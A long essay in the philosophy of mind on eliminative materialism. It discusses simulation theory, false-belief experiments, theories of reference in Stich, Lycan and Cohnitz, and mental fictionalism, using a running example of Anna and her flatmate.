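Observers in the lottery experiment predicted the price of the ticket and also which sentences the man on the film would call grammatical. Nichols and colleagues mention only briefly that the observers were right about the sentences 84 per cent of the time. Harris had suggested that people make such predictions by reading the sentence and noticing whether it sounds right to them, and Nichols and colleagues find this quite plausible. So the same people, in the same half hour, may have used their own minds as a model to predict the man's judgments of grammar and mistaken information to predict the ticket price.

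Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, concluded that it isn't useful to ask whether simulation theory or theory-theory is right, because people use "simulation" for too many different processes. Some of these clearly exist, such as putting yourself in the actual situation (for example, by reading a sentence) and seeing how you respond. But Stich and Nichols considered it controversial that people run their decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires.

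Some philosophers combine simulation and theory. Davies describes a view on which simulation suggests hypotheses about why Anna acted, while a tacit theory supplies the concepts in those hypotheses and helps the flatmate assess them. Goldman suggested that the theory could also grow out of stored simulations. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for following what others think. One is fast but limited and already present in infants, and the other is slower, more flexible and develops later. The ManyBabies results make the fast, early system harder to establish.

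Pluralists go further and hold that people often need neither a theory of beliefs nor a simulation. Kristin Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) that people also predict one another from past behaviour, character, social roles and the situation. The flatmate expects Anna to be home at six because she always is, and he expects the courier to want a signature because couriers do. If Anna does something that baffles him, he can ask her about it.

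A view of this kind is probably right, because people can clearly do all these things. But it could explain any result unless its supporters say when people use each method. As a start, the experiments suggest that simulation should work well when people can easily reproduce the other person's situation, as with a sentence or a sum, and badly when the behaviour depends on a feeling they don't currently have. People should use rules instead when they can't imagine the situation, as young children perhaps do with the red box.

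### Accurate predictions and true attributions

Davies separates claims about how adults understand one another and how children learn to do so from claims about what mental states are and what it takes to have concepts of them. Experiments with chocolate and lottery tickets provide direct evidence about the claims about adults and children, but little evidence about whether anyone has the beliefs that people attribute.

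Wimmer and Perner's own experiment illustrates this, because Maxi was a puppet. The children who passed attributed a false belief to an inanimate object, and the experimenters marked their answers correct. To pass, the children had to understand a story in the way people commonly do. If Maxi had been a living boy, they would also have predicted where he went, but their correct prediction would be no better evidence of separate beliefs than the stranger's success in meeting Fodor at the airport.

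Finding that children everywhere eventually pass the false-belief task, or that infants do, doesn't show that people have beliefs. As Barker argued, an innate and useful way of understanding people could still be false. Cultural differences aren't evidence against beliefs either. Children in Tehran and Melbourne learn about knowledge and opinion in different orders, but they might also learn the names of animals in different orders, and that wouldn't be evidence against the animals' existence.

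A few experiments do test whether particular explanations are true. When Nisbett and Wilson asked why they had chosen a pair of stockings, the shoppers mentioned things like the quality of the knit, and almost all denied that position had made any difference. Since the stockings were identical, a difference in quality can't have been the reason. These shoppers were wrong about what moved them, as Carruthers thinks the man making coffee is. But their mistake doesn't show that they had no beliefs, and it is most naturally described by saying they believed the pair on the right was better made.

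## Whether an account without a theory escapes refutation

Suppose Anna's flatmate has no theory of mind and instead simulates her, or has learned from stories and conversation how to give reasons for what people do. Gordon and Goldman thought this would undermine the first step of the argument for eliminativism, since someone who uses no theory cannot be using a false one. According to Stich and Ravenscroft, whether Gordon and Goldman are right depends on what "folk psychology" refers to, and writers on both sides have used the phrase for very different things.

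People who largely agree about the facts can reach different conclusions because they mean different things by "folk psychology". Mölder (2016), in *Mind and Folk Psychology*, gives the example of Kristin Andrews and Matthew Ratcliffe, who both hold that attributing beliefs and desires is not the main way people understand one another. Andrews uses "folk psychology" for any everyday understanding of other people, so she concludes that it is richer than philosophers supposed. Ratcliffe uses it only for the attribution of beliefs and desires, so he concludes that philosophers should give up the idea.

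### Inside the head or outside it

On an internal reading, "folk psychology" refers to whatever mechanism in the flatmate's head produces his judgements about Anna. On an external reading, it refers to the platitudes that he and nearly everyone else accept, or to a theory someone might construct to systematise them. Such a theory could summarise what people accept even if nothing in anyone's head resembled it.

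Stich and Ravenscroft compare this with a disagreement about grammar. English speakers can tell immediately that "The visitor knocked at the door" is a sentence and that "Door the at knocked visitor the" isn't. A grammar of English is a theory that implies most of these judgements. Some theorists, including Stich in 1972, ask only that it do this and be reasonably simple. Others, including Chomsky and Fodor, also want it to describe rules that speakers store in their heads and use to make the judgements. If speakers turned out to have no stored rules, Stich could still write the kind of grammar he wanted, but Chomsky and Fodor would have no rules to describe.

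The comparison with grammar is helpful but limited. Speakers' judgements largely settle what counts as English, so a grammar that implied all of them could hardly be false. But a theory of the mind could capture every platitude and still be false of everyone, because people's judgements about minds do not settle how minds work.

### What could be false

Stich and Ravenscroft set out the possibilities in a branching diagram, adapted in the table below. A mental model here is a structure in the head that stands for a situation without describing it in sentences.

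| Reading | What "folk psychology" names | Example | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The platitudes people accept | "People who hear knocking usually think someone is at the door" | Yes |
| External | A theory that systematises the platitudes | A few general laws that imply the platitudes, perhaps in unfamiliar terms | Yes |
| Internal | Stored sentences, with rules for using them | A law about how beliefs and desires cause actions, and instructions for applying it to Anna | Yes, but only the sentences |
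| Internal | A network or mental model that maps onto one definite set of propositions | A network from which psychologists could read off a list of claims about people | Yes |
| Internal | Rules only | "If someone hears a noise and goes to the peep-hole, say that she thinks someone is knocking" | No |
| Internal | A network or mental model that maps onto no definite set of propositions | A network that psychologists could translate into sentences in many ways, none better than the others | No |

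An eliminativist who chooses an internal reading therefore relies on a claim about how the brain stores information, and psychologists could show that this claim is false.

Churchland's own views make this bet look risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the idea that a connectionist network stores folk psychology. *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?* (van der Burg and Eardley, 2000) quotes a 1989 passage in which he describes understanding as the activation of prototypes in the brain and calls putting it into words "an entirely secondary matter". If no definite set of propositions corresponds to those prototypes, nothing in the flatmate's head could strictly be false.

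The argument from the small network that judged sixteen propositions raises the same difficulty. If human memory works like that network, people presumably store what they know about one another in the same way, and this knowledge might not map onto definite propositions either. The discovery meant to show that the theory in people's heads is false might instead show that they have no such theory in their heads. Anyone who uses this argument to support eliminativism would be safer with an external reading.

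But such a network may still be capable of error. A floor plan can show a bathroom that the house doesn't have, even though it isn't a set of sentences. Similarly, a network might represent people as having inner states that they lack, even if nobody could translate it into propositions.

Rules can involve mistakes too. The instruction "Water the fern on Tuesdays" cannot be false, but it presupposes that there is a fern. Stich and Ravenscroft acknowledge in a footnote that the rules people use to understand one another, or the concepts in those rules, might have false presuppositions, which eliminativists could attack. They add that someone would first have to clarify what it means for a rule to presuppose something.

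Eliminativists can also argue more simply that people use these rules to arrive at statements. A faulty calculator may contain no claims about arithmetic, but anyone who trusts it and announces that seven times eight is 54 has said something false. Likewise, if the flatmate follows rules and says that Anna thinks someone is knocking, he has made a claim about Anna. If there are no thoughts, his claim is false however he arrived at it.

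People could abandon even rules that make no claims in favour of better ones. Van der Burg and Eardley suggest that folk psychology is more like a collection of technologies than a theory, so people might replace it without refuting it. They doubt Churchland has shown that neuroscience will supply the replacement. He expects the replacement to improve social life, so ordinary people would have to be able to use it. But by his own estimate, a typical specialised system in the brain has about 10⁸ dimensions, enough for one of its states to encode a whole book. Nobody could use that much detail to make everyday decisions, such as whether to open the door. Van der Burg and Eardley also point out that Einstein's physics has not displaced the vocabulary of Newton's.

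### What Stich took back

In 1992 Stich and Nichols had agreed with Gordon and Goldman that simulation theory would undermine eliminativism. Eliminativists say that people understand one another using a radically false theory, and simulationists answer that this claim is itself a radically false theory. Stich and Nichols enjoyed the irony and called the manoeuvre "philosophical jujitsu".

Two years later Stich withdrew the argument, largely because Ravenscroft had persuaded him it was too hasty. He noted that Gerard O'Brien and Ian Hunt had raised much the same objection at about the same time. In *A Conflation of Folk Psychologies*, O'Brien (1993) criticises another of Stich's papers for a similar mistake. He says Stich fails to distinguish the theory of mind implicit in folk psychology from the mechanism that lets people make everyday judgements about minds.

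Simulation theory is about the mechanism. If it is correct, the flatmate has no stored theory of mind, so eliminativists cannot say that his theory is false. But he still agrees that people who hear knocking usually think someone is at the door, and no simulationist denies this. A philosopher could construct a theory that implies this and the other platitudes, and that theory might be seriously mistaken. Stich and Ravenscroft, who doubt that simulation theory is correct, conclude that it would not refute eliminativism but would force its supporters to choose an external reading.

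An internal target for refutation might also remain, since the children who expected Maxi to look in the red box perhaps had a small false theory in their heads. But that theory is about what ignorant people do, and correcting it would not give anyone a reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

### A theory that nobody uses

The external reading gives eliminativists something that can be false, but they may have trouble saying exactly what it is. We can summarise which numbers are even either as those divisible by two or as those ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Both summaries pick out the same numbers, but only one refers to division. Theories of mind might likewise match on every platitude but differ on what lies behind them.

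For example, one philosopher might explain the platitudes about Anna by saying she has two separate inner states, a belief and a desire. Another might say she has a single ranking of the things she could do, and treat "believes" and "wants" as two ways of describing that ranking. If neuroscientists found no separate states, that would refute the first theory but not the second. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that if there is no single way to systematise the platitudes, eliminativists who adopt an external reading have no definite target. The concepts that eliminativists most want to attack may be ones that only a theorist would recognise.

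Eliminativists could answer that any acceptable systematisation has to imply the platitudes, so if the platitudes are false, every such theory is false. This is correct, but it doesn't help them much. To refute the platitude about knocking, they would have to show that people who hear knocking usually think something else, or that they don't think anything. Nobody proposes the first. Showing the second requires a view about what thinking is, and systematisations may differ on that.

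It is also uncertain which platitudes there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may think of pain as essentially an experience that could have had different effects, which would not fit Lewis's account. Nor has anyone checked that most of the platitudes are consistent with one another. By 1994 Lewis was saying that finding the principles of folk psychology is "no mere matter of gathering platitudes", and that people know these principles tacitly, as they know grammar. This sounds closer to an internal reading, on which simulation theory would threaten his account more directly, but his remarks are too brief to settle what he meant.

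It may also be that nobody uses the external theory to understand anyone. At normal speeds, cyclists begin a right turn by turning the handlebars slightly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean to the right. Most cyclists would say that they turn the handlebars to the right. Their account is false, but they ride well without relying on it. If the flatmate simulates Anna, the platitudes he accepts might likewise be false without harming his understanding of her. Stich and Ravenscroft concede that such a theory "may not be all that interesting" as a target for refutation.

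But the theory's idleness is also a problem for its defenders. If people make everyday predictions without using the theory, the success of those predictions, which impressed Fodor, is poor evidence for it, just as riding a bicycle well is poor evidence for the rider's beliefs about how steering works.

Some theory-theorists would say that people use the theory even if they also simulate. Carruthers, in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, allows that simulation may explain how people attribute beliefs and desires to others. But he thinks our understanding of what beliefs and desires *are* comes largely from their place in a commonsense theory. On this view, the flatmate could reach his conclusion about Anna by simulation, but he would need the theory to understand it. Eliminativists would then be attacking a theory that people use, although Gordon would reply that people can acquire the concept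 of belief without a theory.

### Losing beliefs and keeping imagination

Nigel Thomas argues in *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* that simulation theory partly supports eliminativism and partly conflicts with it. He finds two claims in Churchland's eliminativism. The first is that propositional attitudes, understood as real inner states, are not fundamental to human thinking. The second, much more ambitious claim is that as science advances, we will be able to stop treating anything mental, or anything that is about something else, as real. There would then be no puzzle about how the mind is related to the body. Churchland argues in detail for the first claim, and this argument is the main support for the second.

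Thomas thinks Gordon's version of simulation theory strengthens the case against propositional attitudes, because it makes no use of beliefs and desires as things inside the head. But Gordon's version still relies on imagination, pretending, mental images, taking another person's perspective and seeing one thing as another. When the flatmate imagines being Anna, he imagines a visitor who may not exist, and his imagining is about that visitor. If nothing mental exists, he can't do this, and Gordon's account of how he understands Anna is wrong.

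According to Thomas, this changes the problem for philosophers of mind. They would no longer have to begin by explaining how a belief can be about a visitor, but they would have to explain how imagining can be about one. Most accounts say that imagination gets this property from beliefs and other attitudes, so they would not help someone who has given up attitudes. Thomas hopes to explain it directly with the perceptual activity theory of imagery, which *Are Theories of Imagery Theories of Imagination?* (Thomas, 1999) discusses. On this theory, roughly, people imagine a visitor by going through some of the activity of looking at one when nobody is there.

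Thomas shows that an eliminativist can't simply borrow Gordon's theory and keep all of Churchland's ambitions. The eliminativist could still borrow part of it, by saying that the flatmate's brain runs its decision-making process off-line and leaving neuroscientists to describe that process without mentioning imagination. Whether they could do so is as uncertain as whether they could explain behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Alternatively, the eliminativist could deny only that there are beliefs and desires, and accept that people imagine things. This would still be eliminativism, but it would leave much of the mind in place.

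### What Anna's flatmate claims

The distinction between internal and external readings also applies to the narrative practice hypothesis. If Hutto is right, the flatmate understands reasons through an acquired skill and need not have any principles about minds stored in his head. But an eliminativist could still collect what people say when they use the skill. Nobody refutes the tale of Little Red Riding Hood by showing that there was no such girl, because it is fiction. When Anna says "I thought someone was knocking", however, she is talking about herself. On Hutto's account, acting for a reason requires a belief, so if there are no beliefs, nobody has ever acted for a reason.

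This leaves open what such statements imply about the inside of Anna's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes heavy-duty commitments from light-duty ones. On the heavy-duty view, her flatmate claims that there is an item inside Anna with the content that someone is knocking, and that this item helped cause her to go to the door. Fodor and Rosenberg both understand everyday explanations this way, although Fodor thinks they are often true and Rosenberg thinks they never are. The main reason for this view is the word "because". If Anna went to the door because she thought someone was knocking, it seems her thought must have been one of the causes.

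But the wording of an explanation doesn't reliably show what it implies about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the psychologist Lee Ross, in which Jack bought a house because it was secluded and Jill bought one because she wanted privacy. Only the second explanation mentions a mental state, yet most people would say that Jack and Jill had the same reason. A defender of the light-duty view can say that "she wanted privacy" adds nothing about Jill's brain, while a defender of the heavy-duty view can say that the first explanation assumes a desire without mentioning it.

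Adam Toon offers a particularly clear light-duty view. *Mental Fictionalism* explains that he denies that people who talk about mental states are "making a claim about their inner machinery". He regards such talk as a kind of make-believe useful for describing real people. We do something similar when we say that a town is on the heel of Italy. This tells a traveller where to go, and nobody objects that Italy isn't a boot. If the flatmate is using this kind of pretence to describe how Anna behaves, neuroscientists can't refute him by failing to find a belief in her brain. But *Mental Fictionalism* suggests that the view's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

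Hutto (2013), in *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, rejects this kind of protection. He advises defenders of folk psychology to show that the threats to it are unjustified instead of conceding that mental states are fictions. In his view, explanations by reasons can rest on storytelling practices that are neither scientific nor make-believe. This seems a better description of what people do, since Anna isn't pretending when she explains why she went to the door. But if she is sincerely asserting something, her explanation can be false.

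Suppose doctors discover that Anna's skull contains only a radio receiver, and that a team in another city has been controlling all her movements. Her flatmate would probably withdraw his claim that she went to the door because she thought someone was knocking, even though she behaved exactly as he would have expected. So his explanation seems to imply something about what goes on inside her, and treating it as a convenient description of her behaviour leaves this out.

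If the doctors instead found an ordinary brain that stored all its information in the same connections, he would probably see no reason to withdraw anything. He cares whether something in Anna registered the noise and led her to the door, but he has few opinions about how it is built. Ramsey and colleagues would reply that he should withdraw his claim, because he also assumes that one of her beliefs can cause an action while another plays no part in it, and such a brain might not work that way. He would then have to give up either that assumption or the claim that she had the belief.

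## Whether a false theory would mean that beliefs do not exist

If Anna's brain does store everything in the same connections, her flatmate has to conclude either that she has no beliefs or that people were wrong about what beliefs are like. He can't decide between these from the finding alone.

People once thought that whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they went on believing in whales. But when they gave up the theory that demons caused what doctors now call Tourette's syndrome, they concluded that demons did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using Steven Savitt's terms, calls a change of theory *ontologically conservative* if it keeps the old things and revises what people think about them, and *ontologically radical* if it drops them. The change was radical in the case of demons because nothing in modern accounts of strange behaviour is even roughly like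 an evil spirit with supernatural powers. Eliminativists need a reason to expect that a better theory of the mind will likewise contain nothing even roughly like beliefs.

### The premises about words

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, write out the argument with the steps that eliminativists usually leave unstated. Slightly reworded, it goes like this:

1. "Belief" is a central term of the commonsense theory of mind.
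2. That theory is false and radically misleading.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory describes, so the central terms of a radically misleading theory refer to nothing.
4. Therefore "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. Therefore there are no beliefs.

A word refers to the things it is about, as "whale" refers to whales. Step 3 is a theory of reference, which says how a word must be related to things in the world to refer to them. According to *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (Cohnitz 2007), Stich later explained that when he argued against belief in the 1980s, he had assumed that Lewis's account of theoretical terms would supply this step.

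### How near is near enough

Step 3 relies on a descriptive theory of reference, on which a term refers to something only if enough of what people say about that thing is true. Lewis's definition of belief by its role is a theory of this kind, and it allows a state to count as a belief if it nearly fits the role. Without that allowance, one small mistake in what people say about beliefs would mean that beliefs do not exist.

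The toy theory about Anna shows the difference this makes. Call its platitudes P₁ (a knock tends to cause the belief), P₂ (news of burglaries tends to cause the desire) and P₃ (the two together tend to send a person to the peep-hole). With *x* for the belief and *y* for the desire, the strict version of the theory claims

∃*x* ∃*y* (P₁[*x*] ∧ P₂[*y*] ∧ P₃[*x*, *y*]).

Suppose neuroscientists find two states, N1 and N2, that fit the first and third platitudes. But N2 turns out to be a lifelong nosiness that news of burglaries does nothing to produce. The second platitude is then false, and nothing fits the theory perfectly. If we require only that most of the platitudes hold, the claim becomes

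∃*x* ∃*y* ((P₁[*x*] ∧ P₂[*y*]) ∨ (P₁[*x*] ∧ P₃[*x*, *y*]) ∨ (P₂[*y*] ∧ P₃[*x*, *y*])).

N1 and N2 make this true, because they satisfy the middle option. So Anna has both the belief and the desire, and people were wrong only about where the desire comes from.

If instead a knock alone is enough to make Anna go to the peep-hole, and news of burglaries has no lasting effect on her, only the first platitude is true of anything. Nothing comes close to fitting all the platitudes, so on Lewis's account she has neither the belief nor the desire.

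Accepting a near fit can let the wrong state fill a role. Once we drop the second platitude, Anna's being awake also fits the role of *y*, since a person who has heard a knock and is awake will tend to look. A longer list of platitudes would exclude wakefulness, but the more mistakes we allow in the list, the more things will fit.

Counting how many platitudes about belief are true is not enough, because some matter more than others. Most of what villagers said about a supposed witch may have been true, but she was not a witch because she had no supernatural powers. A descriptive theorist therefore has to say which properties a belief must have. Ramsey and colleagues thought that one of these was the ability to cause an action while other beliefs play no part in causing it. If that property is not essential, a brain that stores everything together may still contain something close enough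 to a belief.

### A word for something people misunderstand

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a different theory in the 1970s, called the causal-historical theory of reference. On this theory, someone introduces a word while in contact with an example of the thing, and other speakers learn the word from one another. What they refer to depends on this chain of speakers, even if they have very few true beliefs about the thing.

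Kripke supported the theory with an imaginary case. Suppose all you believe about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but someone else really proved it and Gödel stole the credit. On a simple descriptive theory, you have been talking about this other person whenever you said "Gödel". Most philosophers think you were talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

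William Lycan used this theory against eliminativism in 1988, in a passage that Bishop and Stich quote. Lycan agrees that "belief" is a term of a commonsense theory and that large parts of the theory may be wrong. But he thinks the word "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". A natural kind is a category, such as water or tigers, that exists in nature regardless of people's interests. Lycan expects "belief" to turn out to refer to an inner state that carries information, though perhaps one with few of the properties that common sense gives it.

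If he is right, step 3 of the argument is false, and the commonsense theory could be badly wrong without casting doubt on the existence of beliefs. For generations, people have said "she thinks someone is knocking" about people in roughly Anna's condition. Neuroscientists who found out what that condition was would have discovered what beliefs are, even if it involved every connection in her brain.

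This defence assumes that the chain leads back to a single kind of state. In *Eliminativism as Magic*, Jacobson criticises Stich for also treating beliefs as a natural kind, and thinks that Stich and others infer too much about what exists from how ordinary people talk.

The causal-historical theory also seems to imply that too many things exist. Electrical discharges regularly prompted ancient Greeks to speak of Zeus's thunderbolts. The philosopher James Cornman suggested that the phrase does denote electrical discharges, but few people would conclude that Zeus's thunderbolts are real. Likewise, chemists who talked about phlogiston were often dealing with oxygen. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, makes a similar point about witches. The women accused of witchcraft may all have had something in common, such as being powerless and yet a threat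 to the men in charge. Joyce thinks it would be "madness" to say that to be a witch is to have this property.

The descriptive theory does better with witches, and the causal-historical theory does better with Gödel. Some philosophers conclude that different words refer in different ways. Michael Devitt thinks that a descriptive theory is probably right for "bachelor" and a causal one for many other terms. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich responds by comparing reference with jade. Scientists discovered that jewellers had been calling two different minerals "jade". This caused no trouble, because anyone unsure about a stone can test whether it is either of them. But if there are two kinds of reference, "phlogiston" is related to oxygen in one of these ways and to nothing in the other. We cannot test which relation matters for that word, and the same may be true of "belief".

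### Stich's change of mind

Lycan's objection persuaded Stich that his case against belief depended on which theory of reference was correct. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he explains how he tried to find out and why he gave up.

Stich began by asking people about mistaken theories. The questions, which Cohnitz reproduces, described what Democritus said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and then what modern scientists say. People had to decide whether Democritus or Mendel had been referring to the same things as modern scientists. Stich dropped the project after about a hundred responses because there was little agreement and he could find no principle behind the answers.

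A later study found disagreement about Kripke's case too. Edouard Machery, Stich and two colleagues gave stories based on the case to Americans of European background and to Chinese students in Hong Kong. Most of the Americans gave the answer that the causal-historical theory predicts, while most of the Hong Kong students gave the answer that the descriptive theory predicts. Stich acknowledges that this is a single study. If the result holds up, philosophers cannot settle which theory is right by consulting their own sense of what a word refers to.

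Stich also wondered whether agreement on a theory of reference would have helped. There are many possible relations between words and things, and people may have settled on one of them by historical accident. For a while he concluded that nobody should care if "belief" failed to stand in that relation to anything. John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced him that his reasoning had gone wrong, because it would apply equally to black holes. Whether black holes exist is an important question in physics, and physicists can answer it without a theory of reference. Stich decided that he had mistakenly turned a question about beliefs into a question about the word "belief".

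Bishop and Stich trace the mistake to step 5, which says that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. They agree that reference must obey such seemingly trivial principles, but argue that a philosopher who identifies reference with a particular relation, such as fitting most of a description or standing at the end of a causal chain, must show that this relation obeys them. As far as they knew, nobody had tried. Eliminativists and Lycan both rely on step 5 and reach opposite conclusions, so at least one side must be relying on a relation that does not obey it.

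Philosophers called deflationists hold that principles like step 5 are all there is to reference. They can therefore accept the step without further argument, but they can't use it to find out whether beliefs exist, because they would already need to know that to find out whether "belief" refers to anything.

Stich turned from theories of reference to the history of science. In a comment that the bookseller Powell's prints, Lycan praises the book's investigation of why some theoretical entities are reduced when one theory replaces another while others are eliminated. Stich doubted that any principled criterion separates the two outcomes. If he is right, there may be no clear answer to whether beliefs would still exist if the commonsense theory were false. That would be as awkward for people who think beliefs exist as for eliminativists.

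Stich has also become less hostile to beliefs because psychology has not developed as he expected. In his replies, he says he once assumed that all serious psychology would come to describe the mind as a computer, without mentioning what beliefs are about. Instead, research on how people form beliefs and preferences, and on how children come to understand minds, is flourishing and appears to rely on the everyday notion of belief. He adds that psychologists may be using a different notion under the old name. A review of *Stich and His Critics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Stich's later diagrams of the mind include "belief-boxes" and "desire-boxes".

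### Whether theories of reference can still help

Frank Jackson thinks that Stich gave up too soon. In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (2009), he accepts that words may be related to the world in many ways, but he argues that only one matters when we ask what exists, namely the relation that lets people use words to tell others how they think things are. Stich replies that he has often gone through the eliminativist argument silently, and the question is then what his *thoughts* about beliefs refer to. Jackson cannot answer this with his account of words, because he explains what words refer to by what thoughts are about.

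Cohnitz argues that step 5 needs no separate defence. Someone who holds a descriptive theory will take "there are beliefs" to mean that something satisfies the descriptions people associate with "belief". The theory requires the same thing for the word to refer, so step 5 follows. Someone who holds a causal-historical theory can reason in the same way about the causal chain. Step 5 fails only if we use one theory for its first half and the other for its second. Cohnitz concludes that such arguments are valid after all, and that philosophers are back to asking which theory of reference is true.

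His reply works better for descriptive theories. There were whales before anyone had a word for them, so "there are whales" can hardly mean that something started the causal chain leading to the word "whale". A causal theorist would do better to say that the chain determines which animals we are talking about, and that whether any exist is a question for zoologists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler answer to Stich. Hardly anyone doubts that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing, and people could see this without an agreed theory of reference. Philosophers also lack an agreed theory of causes, but people still distinguish causes from other things. Eliminativists therefore don't need to settle how words refer before claiming that "belief", like "demon", refers to nothing.

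This seems right, but they still have to show that the cases are alike. Something people posited clearly does not exist if nothing does the main job they posited it to do. People posited phlogiston to explain burning, but burning turned out to be combination with oxygen. Nobody, by contrast, had posited whales to explain something that only a fish could do. The main job of a belief is to register how things are and to guide what a person does, given what she wants. If something in Anna did this, discovering that it was not a separate part of her brain would be more like discovering that whales are not fish. But if Rosenberg were right that no brain state is about anything, nothing in Anna could register that someone was knocking, and beliefs, like phlogiston, would not exist.

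### Revising belief or splitting it

In 1960 W. V. Quine asked whether someone who thinks there are only physical states is denying that pains exist or saying what they are, and suggested that the difference is "unreal". Lycan and George Pappas insisted in 1972 that a materialist must choose between the two. If "pain" refers to a brain state, then there are pains. Materialists who accept that beliefs exist can still differ over how much of what people have thought about them to keep. Philosophers call the intermediate positions revisionary materialism.

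The smallest change would be a revised concept of belief. Psychologists might give up the idea that each belief can act separately, let beliefs come in degrees, or adopt clearer standards for deciding what someone believes. Stich describes a woman he calls Mrs T, who had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 and later lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still answer "He was assassinated" when asked what had happened to McKinley, but she could not say what death was or whether she herself was dead. Stich thinks people would deny that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, because they judge what a person believes partly by how closely her other beliefs resemble their own. A psychologist might prefer a concept that does not depend on who is judging.

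Scientists could also split belief into several kinds. In 1997, Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should stop treating emotion as one category, because quick, automatic reactions such as fear have little in common with states such as jealousy and shame, which depend more on thought and culture. Machery has argued similarly that "concept" covers at least three ways of storing information. If belief were split in this way, Anna would still have thought that someone was knocking, just as a jade bracelet is still jade when the jeweller learns which mineral it is. William Ramsey calls such changes *kind dissolution*, to distinguish them from elimination.

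Brain research may encourage people to merge categories as well as split them. Dewhurst describes an area towards the back of the left hemisphere that is active when people read words, classify animals, or handle information from sight or touch. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested giving this area one function, "sensorimotor integration". Critics replied that this label is too broad to explain anything. A category that matches the brain neatly may therefore be less useful than one that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if scientists had to drop every mixed category, they would also have to drop the categories of memory and inference.

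Dennett holds that beliefs exist, but he does not look for them among the parts of the brain. On his view, when we say that Anna thinks someone is knocking, we pick out a pattern in what she does and would do, and what we say is true if the pattern exists. Joyce points out that philosophers misread Dennett when they describe these beliefs as fictions, since he counts them as real but abstract.

### Keeping the talk as a fiction

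Someone who concludes that there are no beliefs still has to decide whether to keep talking about them. Mental fictionalists would keep the talk and treat it as a useful fiction. Joyce distinguishes two versions of this view. According to the first, which Toon's resembles, people already treat talk of beliefs as fiction. According to the second, they have been making false claims and should start treating the talk as fiction.

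The first version is hard to accept as an account of what people do now. Joyce says that people typically drop make-believe when things become serious. But people do not stop talking about beliefs and desires at such moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawyer whom no court would take seriously, because she argues that her client cannot have acted on the beliefs the prosecution mentions when everyone knows that beliefs are unreal.

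In *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, Parent (2024) recommends the second version to eliminativists. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is true if we take it as short for "According to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit", which doesn't imply that Santa exists. Eliminativists could likewise take "Anna thinks someone is knocking" as short for a statement about what follows from the commonsense theory of mind. The theory doesn't mention Anna, but we can combine its general principles with the facts about the noise and where she was standing.

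Parent makes this precise by imagining a list of sentences, *F*, that contains the principles and whatever else the fiction needs. A sentence *p* about the mind then counts as true when

*F* ⊢ *p*,

which means that *p* follows from *F* by formal rules that a computer could apply. Unfortunately "Beliefs exist" also follows from *F*, and eliminativists can't accept that. Parent therefore limits the rule to situations where people cannot manage in practice without talking about beliefs. Elsewhere, eliminativists use the words in the ordinary sense and say that there are no beliefs.

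The most serious objection to treating beliefs as a fiction is what Joyce calls fictionalist suicide. To treat something as a fiction is to make-believe that it is true, and make-believe seems to be the sort of mental state that eliminativists reject. This is worse than the older complaint that eliminativism refutes itself, because eliminativists can state their view without mentioning belief, but fictionalists recommend make-believe as part of theirs.

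Joyce offers a partial answer. Let B be whatever brain state people are in when we would ordinarily say that they believe something, and M the state they are in when we would say that they are make-believing. Fictionalists can advise people to be in M rather than B with regard to "Anna thinks someone is knocking". They can keep using "make-believe" as shorthand, because nobody has a better vocabulary yet. Joyce admits that fictionalism as usually stated would still not be literally correct. Parent's version is less exposed to the objection, because a sentence can follow from a list by formal rules even if nobody pretends anything.

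But Joyce's answer makes it harder to explain why beliefs are fictions. If people are regularly in B when we would ordinarily say that they believe something, "belief" may always have referred to B, and Joyce acknowledges that some philosophers would say so. A fictionalist who disagrees has to name a property that every belief must have and that B lacks.

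## What would become of values that mention beliefs and desires

Suppose Anna's landlord knocks to ask for the rent while she is in the bath, and her flatmate tells her the noise was a loose shutter. Most people would say the flatmate has wronged her by making her believe something false. If Anna has no beliefs, he has not wronged her in that way. Many other things people care about involve beliefs and desires, so eliminativism seems to threaten some of our values as well as our explanations of behaviour.

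### How much people would lose

Fodor warned of an intellectual catastrophe because he thought that nothing, except perhaps our commonsense physics, comes as near to the core of our thinking as explaining people by their beliefs and desires. "We'll be in deep, deep trouble if we have to give it up," he wrote, in a passage that Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of his book.

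Stich and Ravenscroft describe how particular subjects would be damaged if eliminativism were true. Since Descartes, philosophers have tried to work out which beliefs are justified, but if there are no beliefs, none are justified. Anthropologists disagree about whether fear and disgust are biological universals or social constructions, and both sides would be mistaken if eliminativists are right that these states don't exist either. These are mainly losses to inquiry, but someone who thinks it is good to have well-supported beliefs would presumably lose an ideal as well.

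In *Saving Belief*, Baker (1987) argues that we cannot do without concepts like belief, even though we cannot reduce them to concepts from the physical sciences. She concludes that they need no physical foundation. If she is right, nobody has to give up a value because neuroscientists failed to find beliefs. Lycan also thinks philosophers could make a powerful case for beliefs by arguing that we cannot reason or deliberate without them, though he relies on other arguments.

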